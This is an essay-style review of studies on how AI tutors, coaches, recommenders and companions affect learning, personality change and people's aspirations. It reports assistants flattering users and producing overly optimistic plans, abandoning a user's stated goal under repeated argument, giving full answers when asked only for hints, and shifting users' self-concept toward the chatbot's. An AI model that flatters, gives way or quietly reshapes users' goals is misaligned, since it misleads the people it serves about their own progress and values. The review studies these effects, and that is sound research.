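| No AI | 30 | 30 |
| GPT Base | 44 | 25 |
| GPT Tutor | 68 | about 30 |

Although pupils who used GPT Tutor did much better in practice, they ended up no better at maths than pupils who had only their notes and textbooks. The trial gives good evidence that hints are better than answers for pupils who will have to work alone later, but not that a chatbot giving hints is better than no chatbot.

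Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* reports that students who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about how much they could learn with it. This is awkward for defenders of the current self, who rely on people to notice when a helper is failing them, because a pupil who thinks the session went well has no reason to complain. A helper that asks, reminds and then complies should probably also give her a problem to try alone now and then, so that she knows what she is agreeing to.

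The trial provides less evidence about aspiration. Nobody asked these pupils whether they hoped to learn why people value algebra, and many probably just wanted to get through the lesson. GPT Tutor served the school's goal, which some pupils may have shared. The researchers measured performance, so a pupil who finished the term loving maths could have the same score as one who hated it.

The pupils also had no say in which chatbot they got. ChatGPT and some of its competitors now offer study modes that guide learners instead of just giving answers, but a learner can usually turn the mode off when she wants an answer. The Turkish trial is therefore better evidence about schools that choose a tutor for their pupils than about learners who ask their own assistant to teach them rather than give them answers.

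Later work gives some reason to hope that AI tutors can help pupils as well as avoid harming them. Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan (2025), in *GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes*, had GPT-4 run interactive homework sessions for high-school pupils learning English as a second language. They report gains in engagement and learning. A chatbot may be able to help more with homework than in a classroom, because pupils doing homework often get little feedback and have nobody to ask.

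*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* (2026) examined whether students from poorer backgrounds learned to manage their own studying when an AI system supported their online mentoring. The system could not supply answers and dealt only with strategy and reflection. The researchers conclude that AI designed this way can support self-regulation instead of displacing it. They also want longer follow-ups and more work on how the AI's feedback and human oversight together affect whether any gains last. Self-regulation is useful to an aspirant, but a student who plans her revision well may still see no point in the subject.

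The Turkish result may be dated because GPT-4 is an old model, but there is a little evidence that the model's age is not the main factor. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found no significant difference in effects between model versions, between platforms or between shorter and longer interventions. However, it compared only ChatGPT-3.5 with ChatGPT-4, and failing to find a difference is weak evidence that none exists. The concern is still current. FutureEd describes "Faster Completion, Less Learning", a working paper released in June 2026 and not yet peer reviewed, as part of a growing body of evidence that students are using AI to skip the mental work that leads to learning.

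### People who chose a trait to change

People who sign up to change their personality have at least chosen the change themselves. *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021) reports a three-month randomised trial of a smartphone app called PEACH, short for "personality coach", with 1,523 participants. The participants picked one of the Big Five, the broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality, and chose whether to increase or decrease it. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, a later study of the app, just over three-quarters wanted to feel fewer negative emotions, be more conscientious or be more extraverted. A chatbot talked to them twice a day and gave them information, tasks, feedback and encouragement.

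The app was designed to make people aware of the gap between how they were and how they wanted to be, draw on strengths they already had, get them to examine their assumptions, and have them practise new behaviour. Lang's advisor tries to make users aware of that gap by comparing its two models of them. The father at bedtime mostly needs to practise new behaviour.

*Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) summarises the trial's results and then reanalyses its data. People who had the coaching reported greater change than people on a waiting list. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed change, but less of it, and only in people who wanted to increase a trait. The changes were still present three months after the coaching ended. This evidence is stronger than that from most coaching studies because the trial had a comparison group,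 a follow-up and reports from people who knew the participants. Even so, the University of Zurich called for more evidence that digital interventions are effective.

One weakness is that only 552 of the 1,523 participants (36%) filled out the questionnaire at the end of the three months, and those who were making no progress had the least reason to stay. If 100 people start, 36 finish and 24 of those say they have changed, that is two-thirds of the finishers but only about a quarter of those who wanted to change. The participants also knew they had been coached, and after three months of effort it would be a little disheartening to give the same answers as before.

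Olaru and colleagues looked at which parts of each trait had changed in the 552 people who stayed. They compared people working on one trait with people working on a different one, which is a stricter test than comparing them with people on a waiting list, because everyone was being coached. Those who wanted to be more extraverted reported becoming much more sociable, but not more extraverted in other ways. Those who wanted to be more conscientious became moderately more productive and organised, but not more responsible, which is the remaining part of conscientiousness on the questionnaire and means roughly that other people can rely on you. Observers' ratings showed only small changes, none statistically significant, though the groups were much smaller than in the original trial, which made small changes hard to detect.

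The pattern makes sense because a chatbot can suggest talking to one new person today or clearing a desk, and the user can see by evening whether he did it. Becoming someone others can rely on has no equally obvious task. If the same is true of patience, an app could probably help the father shout less often without making him any more interested in his daughter's socks.

A smaller trial suggests that a human coach may help with the harder part. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* (2025) tested an app called Conscientiousness Coach, which had users identify their values, set goals and track them, together with coaching sessions by video or phone. Sixty people began the study, 38 with multiple sclerosis and 22 healthy older adults, and 44 remained after 12 weeks. Among those who had the coaching, self-rated conscientiousness rose by 0.93 standard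 deviations, which is a large gain, and dependability scores rose by 0.52. People on a waiting list showed no change.

Dependability is close to responsibility, which did not change among PEACH users. The two studies don't establish that the human coach made the difference, because they used different questionnaires and very different people, and with 44 participants a few unusual cases could change the result. The coach may have helped, since it is more embarrassing to tell a person that you let somebody down than to tell an app. The reported gains in dependability also rest on participants' ratings of themselves, and other people are better placed to judge that quality.

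### A week with GROW

Newer AI coaches converse much more naturally than PEACH did, but researchers have so far tested some far less thoroughly. *GROW* (Shah, Lalwani and Salam, 2026) presents a coach for university students built on an OpenAI language model. The coach first asks the student what matters to her in areas such as studies and relationships, and has her rate from 1 to 7 how closely her recent actions match it. It then helps her turn a general wish into a goal that is specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. It also puts check-ins in her calendar and shows her progress on a dashboard.

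In one sample conversation, a student who wants stress relief agrees, after a few questions, to play her guitar for ten minutes every day and to keep it near her bed. This is sensible coaching for someone who knows what stress relief would be like. The same student says she wants to put effort into her relationships and make time for her people. If the coach turned that into two phone calls a week, she might make the calls and never ask what else effort involves. The designers let students revise a goal whenever they like, but a student needs some reason to think the goal is wrong.

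Thirty undergraduates used GROW for a week, with no comparison group. Use was required for the first four days and optional after that. Students generally liked it, and 87% called the chatbot somewhat or very helpful for their goals. Once use became optional, 11 students kept using it daily, five used it intermittently, six opened it once or twice, and eight stopped. Most of those whose use declined blamed midterms, and some said they had already achieved their goals.

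The students' scores on a well-being questionnaire fell by about 0.15 over the first four days, which is close to no change, and then rose by about 0.45 after use became optional, when many students were using the coach less. They may have needed time to benefit from it, or their exams may have been ending. The study had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell, and Shah and colleagues accept that they cannot credit GROW with the change. The biggest gains were in positive emotion, engagement and accomplishment, not in meaning in life, which is the part of the questionnaire closest to what an aspirant is after.

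### Meeting a more fluent self

Some designers try to show people the self they want to become, on the theory that a vivid picture will motivate them. In *AI Twin*, a learner speaks English with an AI conversation partner. Before the partner replies, the tool rephrases what she said in better English, using a copy of her own voice. If she asks for "one hot latte... medium size", she hears herself say, "Can I have a medium hot latte?"

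The researchers tested it on 20 Korean adults, who each spent about an hour trying three kinds of feedback in random order: written corrections, rephrasing in a neutral American voice, and rephrasing in their own voice. On a six-point scale of emotional engagement, which covered enjoyment and freedom from anxiety, written corrections averaged 4.03, the neutral voice 4.77 and the learner's own voice 4.83. Learners clearly found rephrasing more pleasant than correction, but the difference between the two voices was negligible. The scores therefore give no reason to think that hearing oneself speak well adds much to hearing another good speaker.

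In interviews, 13 of the 20 learners called the twin the most motivating. One said it made her feel she could speak like that too if she polished her English a little more, though the gap between the two versions sometimes made her timid. Another preferred the neutral voice and envied the woman it seemed to belong to. For her, imitating someone else worked at least as well as hearing a version of herself, much as the music student might learn more from the woman in the next seat than from imagining her own future.

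While building the tool, the designers tried giving learners the fluency of a native speaker, but learners often found the result "too fluent" to recognise as their own voice. The designers settled on a level of fluency between the learner's own and the ideal. Perhaps any picture of a future self has to be different enough to give the person something to aim at, yet close enough that they still recognise themselves. The study did not measure whether anyone's English improved.

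In *Possible You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues tried showing people several futures at once. Their system asks about a person's interests and hopes, then produces portraits and first-person stories of six future selves in different careers. The person names three of the careers, and the system chooses the other three based on patterns in her answers. For a sample user who hoped to be an astronaut, a game designer or a travel writer, the system added chef, urban planner and science educator.

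The researchers ran an experiment with 209 people aged 18 to 24, recruited online. Some saw portraits of six future selves, and others saw only one. Two more groups read impersonal descriptions of six careers or one, and a comparison group explored a US government jobs website. People who saw six options felt more connected to their future selves afterwards than the comparison group did, while those who saw only one did not differ reliably from it. Neither approach had a significant effect on commitment to a career. The analysis combined everyone who saw six options, whether as portraits or impersonal descriptions, so the benefit may come more from having a choice than from seeing oneself in a future career.

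That is mildly encouraging for people who worry about AI filling in aspirations, since the researchers detected no harm from offering several pictures, and doing so may have helped. But they measured everything immediately afterwards. It would be more useful to know what people did in the following months, such as whether the would-be astronaut had looked into urban planning.

### What people click and what they wish they clicked

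The best direct comparison between what people want now and what they would ideally want comes from news recommendations. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first measured both kinds of preference. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts of news articles and asked them to rate, on a 100-point scale, how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. Someone might rate a celebrity's paternity scandal 70 on the first question and 25 on the second, and some personal finance tips 40 and 75.

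The researchers then trained models to predict both numbers from a person's other choices, including which articles she wanted to save for later. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and the system then recommended one more article to each person. It chose the article by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. Everyone had to read the recommended article, even if they had said they would rather not. Both kinds of personalized recommendation did better than random ones on every measure. The two methods often picked the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom their picks differed.

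| | Chosen by actual preference | Chosen by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected the recommendation to make them better off | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Although people enjoyed the recommendations based on their ideal preferences less, they were gladder to have received them. They were also willing to pay about 19% more for the service and were more likely to think the company had their interests at heart. So a company can serve the preferences people wish they had without making them resent it. Defenders of the current self can also welcome this result, because nobody in the experiment overrode a request.

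Before reading, people with ideal recommendations were already 0.69 points ahead on whether the recommendation would make them better off, and after reading they were 0.71 points ahead. The article seems to have added almost nothing to the difference. People may largely have been judging what kind of article it was, since most of us think that reading about personal finance does us more good than reading about a paternity scandal, whether or not we remember any of it.

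It is also unclear whose ideal the system was serving. It inferred the new participants' reading ideals from their reactions, using patterns it had found in other people, and never asked them what those ideals were. This is a reasonable way to choose a news article, and the predictions were good enough to be useful. But a person with unusual ideals, or ideals she has hardly begun to form, would tend to get what people with similar clicks aspire to.

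Khambatta and colleagues tested one article on one occasion, so nobody's tastes had time to change. They also asked how likely people were to read similar articles in future, which is about as close as the experiment came to measuring a developing taste. They had predicted that recommendations based on actual preferences would do better on this measure, and it was the only one of their 11 predictions that failed. The experiment doesn't show whether someone who got recommendations based on their ideal preferences every day for a year would come to prefer them or come to see them as reading they keep putting off.

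A test closer to the music student's case would let listeners pick a genre they hardly know and give them a playlist tool that favored it for a couple of months. Researchers could then record what the listeners played after the tool stopped making suggestions, which would measure their listening directly instead of relying on ratings. Some people who pick a genre would listen to more of it even without the tool, so the test would need a comparison group who also picked a genre but didn't get the tool.

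### Enjoying help and being glad of it

The findings on news readers and maths pupils seem to conflict on whether people can judge the help they get. The readers enjoyed one article and thought better of the other, so they could evidently tell pleasure from benefit. The pupils could not tell that practising with GPT Base had left them worse at maths. A test could have shown them this, but the readers never faced one. If Khambatta and colleagues had checked a month later whether anyone's finances had improved, the readers might have proved too optimistic too.

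Asked which system taught them best, nine of the English learners chose the written corrections and nine chose the twin. Asked which they would use, six chose the corrections and ten chose the twin. So at least a few would not choose the system they thought taught them best. One learner said the corrections felt like having someone beside him constantly telling him he was wrong. Choosing the more pleasant tool is reasonable, because a tool people can bear to use may teach them more over a year than a better one they abandon in a week. The choice is a problem only if the pleasant tool teaches nothing, and an hour's trial could not show whether it did.

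Some people want to be pushed harder. One GROW student, whose coach was designed to be warm and encouraging, complained that it always agreed with him and wished it would ask more questions. He had noticed the difference between being encouraged and being helped. A father who got the same treatment after a bad evening might notice it too, but probably not until later.

People's opinion of a helper also differs from how much they use it. Most GROW students found the coach helpful, yet nearly half hardly used it or gave it up as soon as they could. In the news experiment, ideal recommendations drew 12 percentage points fewer clicks, while people's willingness to use the service again rose by only 0.18 on a seven-point scale. A company that sells advertising would lose revenue by serving ideal preferences, at least at first, though one that sells subscriptions might gain. Khambatta and colleagues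 suggest that regulators encourage companies to disclose their recommenders' goals and let people set those goals themselves, for instance by asking for more about saving for retirement and less celebrity gossip.

Leaving isn't always a failure. The students who stopped because they had achieved their goals did what a good coach would want, and a defender of the current self would say the same of those who decided they had better things to do in exam week. A company counting daily users would record both groups as losses.

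### Whether anyone came to hold a new value

In most of these trials, people already understood what they were aiming for. The pupils knew what an exam mark was for, and the news readers could have explained why they ought to read about pensions. This is ambition or self-cultivation, as it was for the music student's classmates. The trials are good evidence about helping people do what they already have reason to do, which is much of what anyone wants from a tutor or a coach.

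The PEACH users who became more sociable are the most likely to have gained a new value, since the change lasted for months and, in the original trial, people close to users who wanted more of a trait noticed some increase in it. A shy woman who used the app might now go to birthday dinners because she has discovered what is good about spending an evening with people who know her well. Or she might always have known that but been frightened, in which case the app helped her lose a fear, which may be just as welcome. Her sociability score couldn't distinguish these explanations because it would rise by the same amount in both cases.

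Questionnaires are also a problem for aspirants because aspirants are supposed to change their idea of what they are rating. Olaru and colleagues point out that self-reflection during coaching may change how people understand and answer the questions. In September, the father might rate his patience 6 out of 10 because he thinks patience means keeping his voice down, which he manages most evenings. By the following summer, he has learned to notice when his daughter needs more time and how often he hurries her, so he gives himself 5. He has made more progress than a father whose score rose to 9 because he never questioned what patience was, but in a trial his lower score would count as a decline.

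It would help to ask his wife and children, and to ask him in the summer to rate the father he was in September by the standards he holds now. He might say 2, though such ratings are biased because people who have worked hard at something like to think they started out worse than they did. Still, if his revised ratings agreed with his family's, vanity would be hard to accept as the explanation.

A trial of music tutors would be easier to arrange. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who say they want to love classical music and randomly assign them to a tutor who plays what they ask for, one who plays only quartets, or one who teaches them to listen and lets them choose. A year after the last lesson, when participants no longer had a tutor to please, someone unconnected with the lessons could offer each of them a choice between a ticket to a quartet concert and its value in cash.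 The researchers would have to count the people who dropped out as well as those who stayed. People who love music usually have opinions about performances, so the researchers could also play everyone two performances of an unfamiliar movement and ask which they preferred and why.

The three tutors would judge the results differently. Suppose a student listened closely all winter and then took the cash. The first tutor would want to know whether she had enjoyed her lessons. The second would have failed to make her love quartets. The third might be content, provided she could say what she had heard in the music and why it wasn't for her.

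## What AI assistants do to the goals people bring them

If a father tells an assistant in September that he wants to become patient, it may still hold him to that goal in the spring. It may instead have dropped the goal once he complained, or the way it talked to him may have slightly changed what he wants. Researchers have begun to look for all of these outcomes, though so far mostly with simulated users or in single sessions.

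### The bicycle and the credit card

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces GoalPref-Bench, a set of 250 scenarios in which something a user wants now conflicts with a longer-term goal. The benchmark tests whether an assistant keeps to the goal when the user argues against it. Kelley and Riedl listed conflicts in areas such as health and money, and GPT-4o turned each one into a detailed case. In one, a person needs to stick to a budget but wants reasons to buy something.

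An invented case on that theme, in the benchmark's format, might involve a man who genuinely wants to pay off £3,000 on his credit card but strongly prefers to buy a £900 bicycle this week. The assistant's job is to help him clear the debt. It has figures he lacks: at 2% interest a month, payments of £300 a month would clear the card in about eleven months, and the bicycle would add about four more. Its instructions also explain why frank advice would help him and why agreeing with him is tempting, since satisfied customers leave good reviews.

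The assistant advises him to wait. Another copy of the same model, playing the man, then argues with it for ten rounds. He says that he will save on bus fares, plays down the interest and asks for an easier way. After each round, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, compares the assistant's latest reply with its first and judges whether the latest reply still serves the goal. If the assistant has started helping him choose a payment plan for the bicycle, it has given in.

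Kelley and Riedl ran this test on only one model, the July 2025 version of Qwen3 235B, so their results can't show how assistants compare. Their estimate implies that the model's odds of giving way rose by about 42% with each round of argument. If it had a 5% chance of giving way in the first round, it would have about a 55% chance by the tenth.

Giving the assistant a short description of the user's age, work and personality made no detectable difference by itself to how often it gave way. But when the simulated user argued from his own life, the odds of the assistant giving way were roughly 4.6 times as high as with impersonal arguments. For example, the man might say that his late father taught him to ride and that he dreads the bus. A good listener would take this seriously, but it doesn't change the interest rate.

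Kelley and Riedl think that whether personal information does harm depends on the assistant's role. They gave nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 Mini, requests for personal advice with and without a description of the user. The judge found the reply written with the description more emotionally validating in 66% of comparisons (50% would mean no difference), but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 27%. In debates, however, a description made the models more open to the user's opinion in 70% of comparisons. Kelley and Riedl conclude that personal information makes a model more independent when it acts as an adviser and more compliant when it acts as a peer.

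If so, knowing the user well is less risky for the father's coach than for the shy woman's companion. But Kelley and Riedl class the goal scenarios as conversations between peers, even though the assistant in them is told to help a client reach a goal, as an adviser would. Their advice tests also involved only one reply each, so nobody argued back, and a model may give in to a persistent user whatever its role.

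Giving way isn't always a mistake. The simulated man still wants to clear his debt in the tenth round because he was instructed to, whereas a real man might have changed his mind. A model that held every user to their original goal would get a perfect score, so the benchmark tests only one side of Lang's Anchoring Problem. A fairer version would include some users who really have given up the goal, and would count continuing to press them as an error. Defenders of the current self would also object that if the man still wants the bicycle after hearing about the interest, the assistant should help him find a good one.

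The man has an ambition, since he knows exactly what a paid-off credit card is. A scenario of this kind would be hard to write for an aspirant. The format requires a one-sentence goal and facts about what reaching it would take, but nobody could write down in advance what the music student will find in quartets.

### Asking for a hint and getting the answer

*HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests how 20 models from five developers respond to a single message. It covers six kinds of behaviour that the researchers think help people direct their own lives, with 500 simulated messages for each. OpenAI's o3 marked every reply out of ten, deducting points for specified faults, and the researchers turned the average into a percentage. The behaviours below matter most to aspirants.

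| What the assistant should do | What the simulated user does | Average of 20 models | A high scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out something the answer depends on | 12.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), 66.9% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Grok-3, 48.3% each |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% | Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), 93.5% |
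| Defer important decisions | Asks the model to make a major life decision | 38.7% | Anthropic's models, 60.7% on average |
| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value that conflicts with something like money | 41.6% | Meta's models, 56.2% on average |

The learning test comes close to the case of question six. In one message, a statistics student asks why adjusted R-squared keeps falling as she adds variables to her model, and asks the assistant not to explain it directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked her what the measure penalises and suggested that she add some random variables and watch what happened, which scored ten. The older Claude 3 Haiku explained the answer and scored zero. Most replies were more like Haiku's, with a full explanation and the answer at the end. These users had said "teach me, don't tell me" in the message the model was answering, so such replies failed to give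 them what they wanted now, as well as failing the people they might become.

The learning scores are also the least certain. When 468 people marked a sample of the replies, their agreement with o3 was 0.29 on learning and 0.72 on deferring decisions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may disagree with one another about what encourages someone to learn.

For an aspirant, the low score for asking questions is perhaps the most worrying. The father who wants help with patience doesn't say what he means by it, so an assistant that doesn't ask will have to choose for him. When Sturgeon and colleagues added almost anything to the message, such as a word limit, even the model that asked questions most often did it much less. A company that adds its own instructions to a model could lose this behaviour without noticing.

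Anthropic's models supported users best overall but did worst at avoiding value manipulation, averaging 23.3%. The users in that test had unusual values, such as a preference for palindromic numbers, and the models were supposed to help them act on those values even if it cost them some money. The test is relevant to aspirants because their goals can look just as pointless to an outsider. The researchers read the replies themselves and found that models generally did accept the users' values, so the low scores may overstate the problem.

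All these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) covers newer ones. It reports pass rates for ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, on 26 benchmarks, two of which cover human agency and emotional dependence. A pass rate is a different measure from an average mark out of ten, so comparing them can't show whether assistants have improved.

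### Plans with no bad weeks

An assistant can neglect a person's aspiration while agreeing with everything he says about it. For *Your plan may succeed, but what about failure?*, Wang and Liu (2025) watched 14 people use ChatGPT to plan something long-term and interviewed them about it, in sessions of about two hours. Participants' ages ranged from 20 to over 80. Some were planning a holiday or trying to lose weight, and one wanted to get on better with his girlfriend. An 81-year-old told ChatGPT that their goal in life was to learn more about how the world works, and asked for advice. That person was probably the closest to an aspirant, since nobody can say beforehand what such learning will lead to.

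Participants liked that ChatGPT broke large goals into steps, and several found that it made them think, which is part of what a teacher does. A doctoral student who wanted to manage anxiety said that when ChatGPT asked why they felt anxious, "I started to think about it myself". The 81-year-old said that it "pushes my thinking".

Wang and Liu also found that ChatGPT's replies were often flattering or too optimistic. Its plans assumed things would go well and left out likely setbacks. A participant who hoped to become a health influencer said, "If it didn't compliment people so much, it would be more believable." Another, who had asked for a schedule of study and exercise, thought it wasn't "real-life enough".

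Suppose the father gets a six-week plan for becoming patient that doesn't prepare him for bad evenings. When he shouts in the third week, he may decide that he isn't the kind of man who can be patient, and may then begin to think that patience was never worth much. Compliments could also lead him to stop trying. If the assistant tells him that only a thoughtful father would have asked, he may feel that he is most of the way there.

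The interviews don't show how often either thing happens. The participants worked with a researcher beside them, some using prompts the researcher had written, and nobody checked whether they carried out their plans. Wang and Liu infer that the optimism made people overconfident, but they didn't measure confidence. Their remedies are sensible anyway. They want assistants to point out where people commonly fail, include a fallback in the plan, and let users choose how much encouragement they get. The father could get much of this today by asking what he should do on the evening after he shouts.

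*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests flattery more directly. Kelley and Riedl report its finding that flattering AI led people to judge their own behaviour as more righteous and made them less willing to repair conflicts with others. The father receives this kind of flattery whenever his coach agrees that anybody would have shouted. Willingness to repair a conflict is only an intention, and people who feel righteous at first may still apologise later. But for someone trying to become patient, apologising to the children is much of the practice. If the father apologises less often, he gets less of that practice, even if he still sincerely says he wants to be patient.

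The coach can avoid this and still be warm. The nine models that gave personal advice were both more validating and more critical, so a coach can acknowledge that the evening sounds exhausting and then ask what the children did after he shouted. Kelley and Riedl point out that people may still mistake a warm, tentative reply for agreement, however critical its content is.

### Nine minutes with GPT-4o

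In the experiments so far, the goal stays the same and the assistant either serves it or doesn't. An assistant might also change the person who has the goal. *AI-exhibited Personality Traits Can Shape Human Self-concept through Conversations* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people see their own personality as more like a chatbot's after talking to it.

The researchers recruited adults in the United States online, and 92 completed the experiment. Each person first rated how well 20 personality traits, 12 positive and 8 negative, described them, from 0 to 100%. Then they chatted with GPT-4o for 5 to 15 minutes, nine on average. Half, chosen at random, discussed personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half discussed impersonal ones, such as why cats are so popular on the internet. Afterwards everyone rated themselves on the same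 traits again.

To find out what GPT-4o's own personality was like, the researchers had it fill in the same questionnaire 100 times and averaged its answers. Whether a language model has a personality is disputable, but the participants' average ratings of the chatbot matched its ratings of itself very closely. The researchers then measured how far each person was from GPT-4o by adding up the differences on all the traits:

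*D* = |*s*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>| + |*s*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>| + … + |*s*<sub>20</sub> − *a*<sub>20</sub>|

Here *s* is the person's rating of a trait and *a* is GPT-4o's, with 100% counting as 1. In the personal group, people's average distance from GPT-4o fell from 4.19 before the chat to 3.83 after it. Dividing these distances by 20 gives the average gap per trait.

| Average gap per trait, in points out of 100 | Before | After | Change |
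|---|---|---|---|
| Between a person and GPT-4o, personal topics | 20.9 | 19.2 | −1.8 |
| Between a person and GPT-4o, impersonal topics | 22.7 | 21.9 | −0.8 |
| Between two people, personal topics | 26.6 | 25.3 | −1.3 |

The change was statistically significant only in the personal group. People who had talked about themselves also ended up slightly more like one another, as one would expect if they had all moved towards the same chatbot. People who chatted for longer tended to move further. In the personal group, 33 of the 46 said they had noticed no change in how they saw themselves. The chatbot can't have caused the change just by telling people what they were like, because only about 0.7% of the exchanges mentioned any of the traits.

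The shift is statistically significant but small. Across both groups, people's ratings moved up or down by about 8 points per trait between the two questionnaires, but ended only about 1.3 points closer to GPT-4o. The evidence that people became more alike is also weaker than its very low p-value suggests, because Li and colleagues treated 1,035 pairs of people as separate observations when all the pairs came from the same 46 participants.

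The impersonal group is a useful control because it also filled in the questionnaire twice. If some of the movement came from answering the same questions again, it should appear in both groups, which leaves about one point per trait for the personal topics to explain. But no group talked about personal topics with someone else or wrote about them in a diary. Someone who has just spent nine minutes imagining a life without money worries may rate herself as more cheerful. If GPT-4o also rates itself as cheerful, her ratings will have moved towards its ratings even though it didn't influence her. Li and colleagues suggest experiments that vary the chatbot's personality, which would help to settle this. If people rated themselves as gloomier after talking to a gloomy chatbot, the topic could hardly be the cause.

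People influence each other in the same way. Li and colleagues modelled their experiment on one in which two people's views of themselves converged after a single conversation. But a person's friends have different personalities and pull her in different directions, while millions of people may talk to the same model. If small shifts add up over many conversations, people could become more alike in how they see themselves, and perhaps in what they can imagine becoming, which is the subject of Fazelpour and Magnani's idea of aspirational harm. Li and colleagues treat the shifts they found as short-term and didn't test whether they last or accumulate.

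Participants whose self-image moved closer to GPT-4o also enjoyed the conversation more. The researchers' analysis suggests that these participants understood the chatbot better and so felt that it shared their view of things. The experiment didn't vary how far people moved, so enjoying the conversation may equally have caused them to move further. Either way, a company that tunes its chatbot for enjoyment might unintentionally increase the chatbot's influence on how people see themselves.

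Someone's description of herself can change without any change in what she aspires to. The shy woman might rate her sociability 42 before talking to her companion and 44 afterwards, but want to be a better friend just as much as before. The change could even work against her aspiration. Li and colleagues imagine somebody who is indifferent to other people but comes to believe, after talking to an enthusiastic chatbot, that he is enthusiastic too. He would see less need to change, and the people around him would notice no improvement. To learn about aspiration, the researchers would have had to ask people how they would like to be on each of the 20 traits, as well as how they were.

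### What a companion never sees

Such an influence would have the most time to work in companion apps, because people return to them for months. Leuenberger reports in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that Replika alone passed 40 million users in 2025. She argues that companions offer some of what a person needs to change. Talking to one can prompt reflection, as keeping a diary does, and a user can try out ways of being that would embarrass her in front of other people. The shy woman could practise telling a friend that she felt left out, and find out whether she wants to be someone who says such things.

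But the companion has only her account to go on. She looked at her phone for most of the last dinner, and unless she mentions it, the companion can't take it into account. If she is unkind to the companion, it won't react as a hurt friend would, so she may not realise it. Leuenberger thinks this agreeableness can leave users with a false picture of themselves that serves them badly with other people. The company can also change the companion at any time, and with it the example of friendship she has been learning from. Some users were heartbroken when Replika's maker altered its chatbot's personality.

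Shi (2026), in *Relational Co-Adaptation in Emotionally Supportive AI*, expects users' standards to change too. Her main example is isolated older people, for whom AI companions do seem to reduce loneliness. Shi argues that people gradually come to judge their human relationships against the companion and find them hard work. If this happened to the shy woman, her aspiration would have changed even though she described it in the same words.

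Shi proposes that designers deliberately limit companions, for example by making them unavailable at some hours, so that users have reason to turn to other people. This suits the shy woman, who has friends to call, much better than a widower with nobody to call at three in the morning. Shi recognises this difficulty. People who turn to a companion because nobody else is there often take a suggestion to contact friends or family as a rejection.

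Leuenberger and Shi make plausible arguments about what companions may do, but they don't establish how often it happens, or how many users find that practising with a companion makes their friends easier to talk to. Shi calls for studies of companion users' relationships over months and years.

### Two coaches with different ideas of patience

The people in Li and colleagues' experiment spent nine minutes with a chatbot, and Wang and Liu's participants spent about two hours with a researcher and ChatGPT. Neither study followed participants beyond that day. GoalPref-Bench and HumanAgencyBench used simulated people, who have no aspirations to change. These are reasonable ways to find out how an assistant behaves and whether it can affect someone briefly, but an aspiration takes months or years.

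Longer trials are feasible. In 2025 Fang and colleagues published a longitudinal randomised trial of chatbot use, from which Li and colleagues took their conversation topics. That trial studied psychosocial effects, though, and a person can become more or less lonely without changing what they hope to become.

To test whether an AI changes what people aspire to, researchers could recruit several hundred parents who want to be more patient. Before anyone used an AI, the parents would watch short bedtime scenes and choose the parent they would most like to resemble. In one scene a parent might stay calm but a little bored, while in another a mother raises her voice once and then gets interested in why her son won't lie down. The researchers would then randomly assign each participant to use an AI coach that treats patience mainly as staying calm, use one that treats it mainly as taking an interest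 in the child, or keep a diary. After three months the coaches would stop, and six months after that everyone would choose again from new scenes.

People who think about patience for three months will probably change their idea of it, so a before-and-after comparison with a single coach couldn't show whether the coach caused the change. Using two coaches solves this problem. Suppose 40% of each group chose the interested parent at the start. At the end, 50% of the diary group choose her, as do 60% of the group whose coach favoured interest and 30% of the group whose coach favoured calm. The diary group's 10-point rise would show the effect of reflection without an AI. The 30-point gap between the other two groups would be due to the coaches, since those groups otherwise differed only by chance.

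Parents might only have picked up their coach's vocabulary, so the researchers should also offer them a choice between two free classes that each take an evening, one on keeping one's temper and one on how four-year-olds think. The researchers could also ask the children's other parent what had changed at bedtime, without saying which coach the family had used.

The parents would have to agree beforehand to use a coach that might have a particular idea of patience. At the end, the researchers would tell them what that idea was and should let them choose again. A father who drops the idea as soon as he learns where it came from probably absorbed it without thinking. If he keeps it, he may have learned something, but he would probably keep it anyway if it were the only idea of patience he had met. The researchers should therefore show him what the other coach taught and ask why he prefers his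 own coach's idea before they draw that conclusion.
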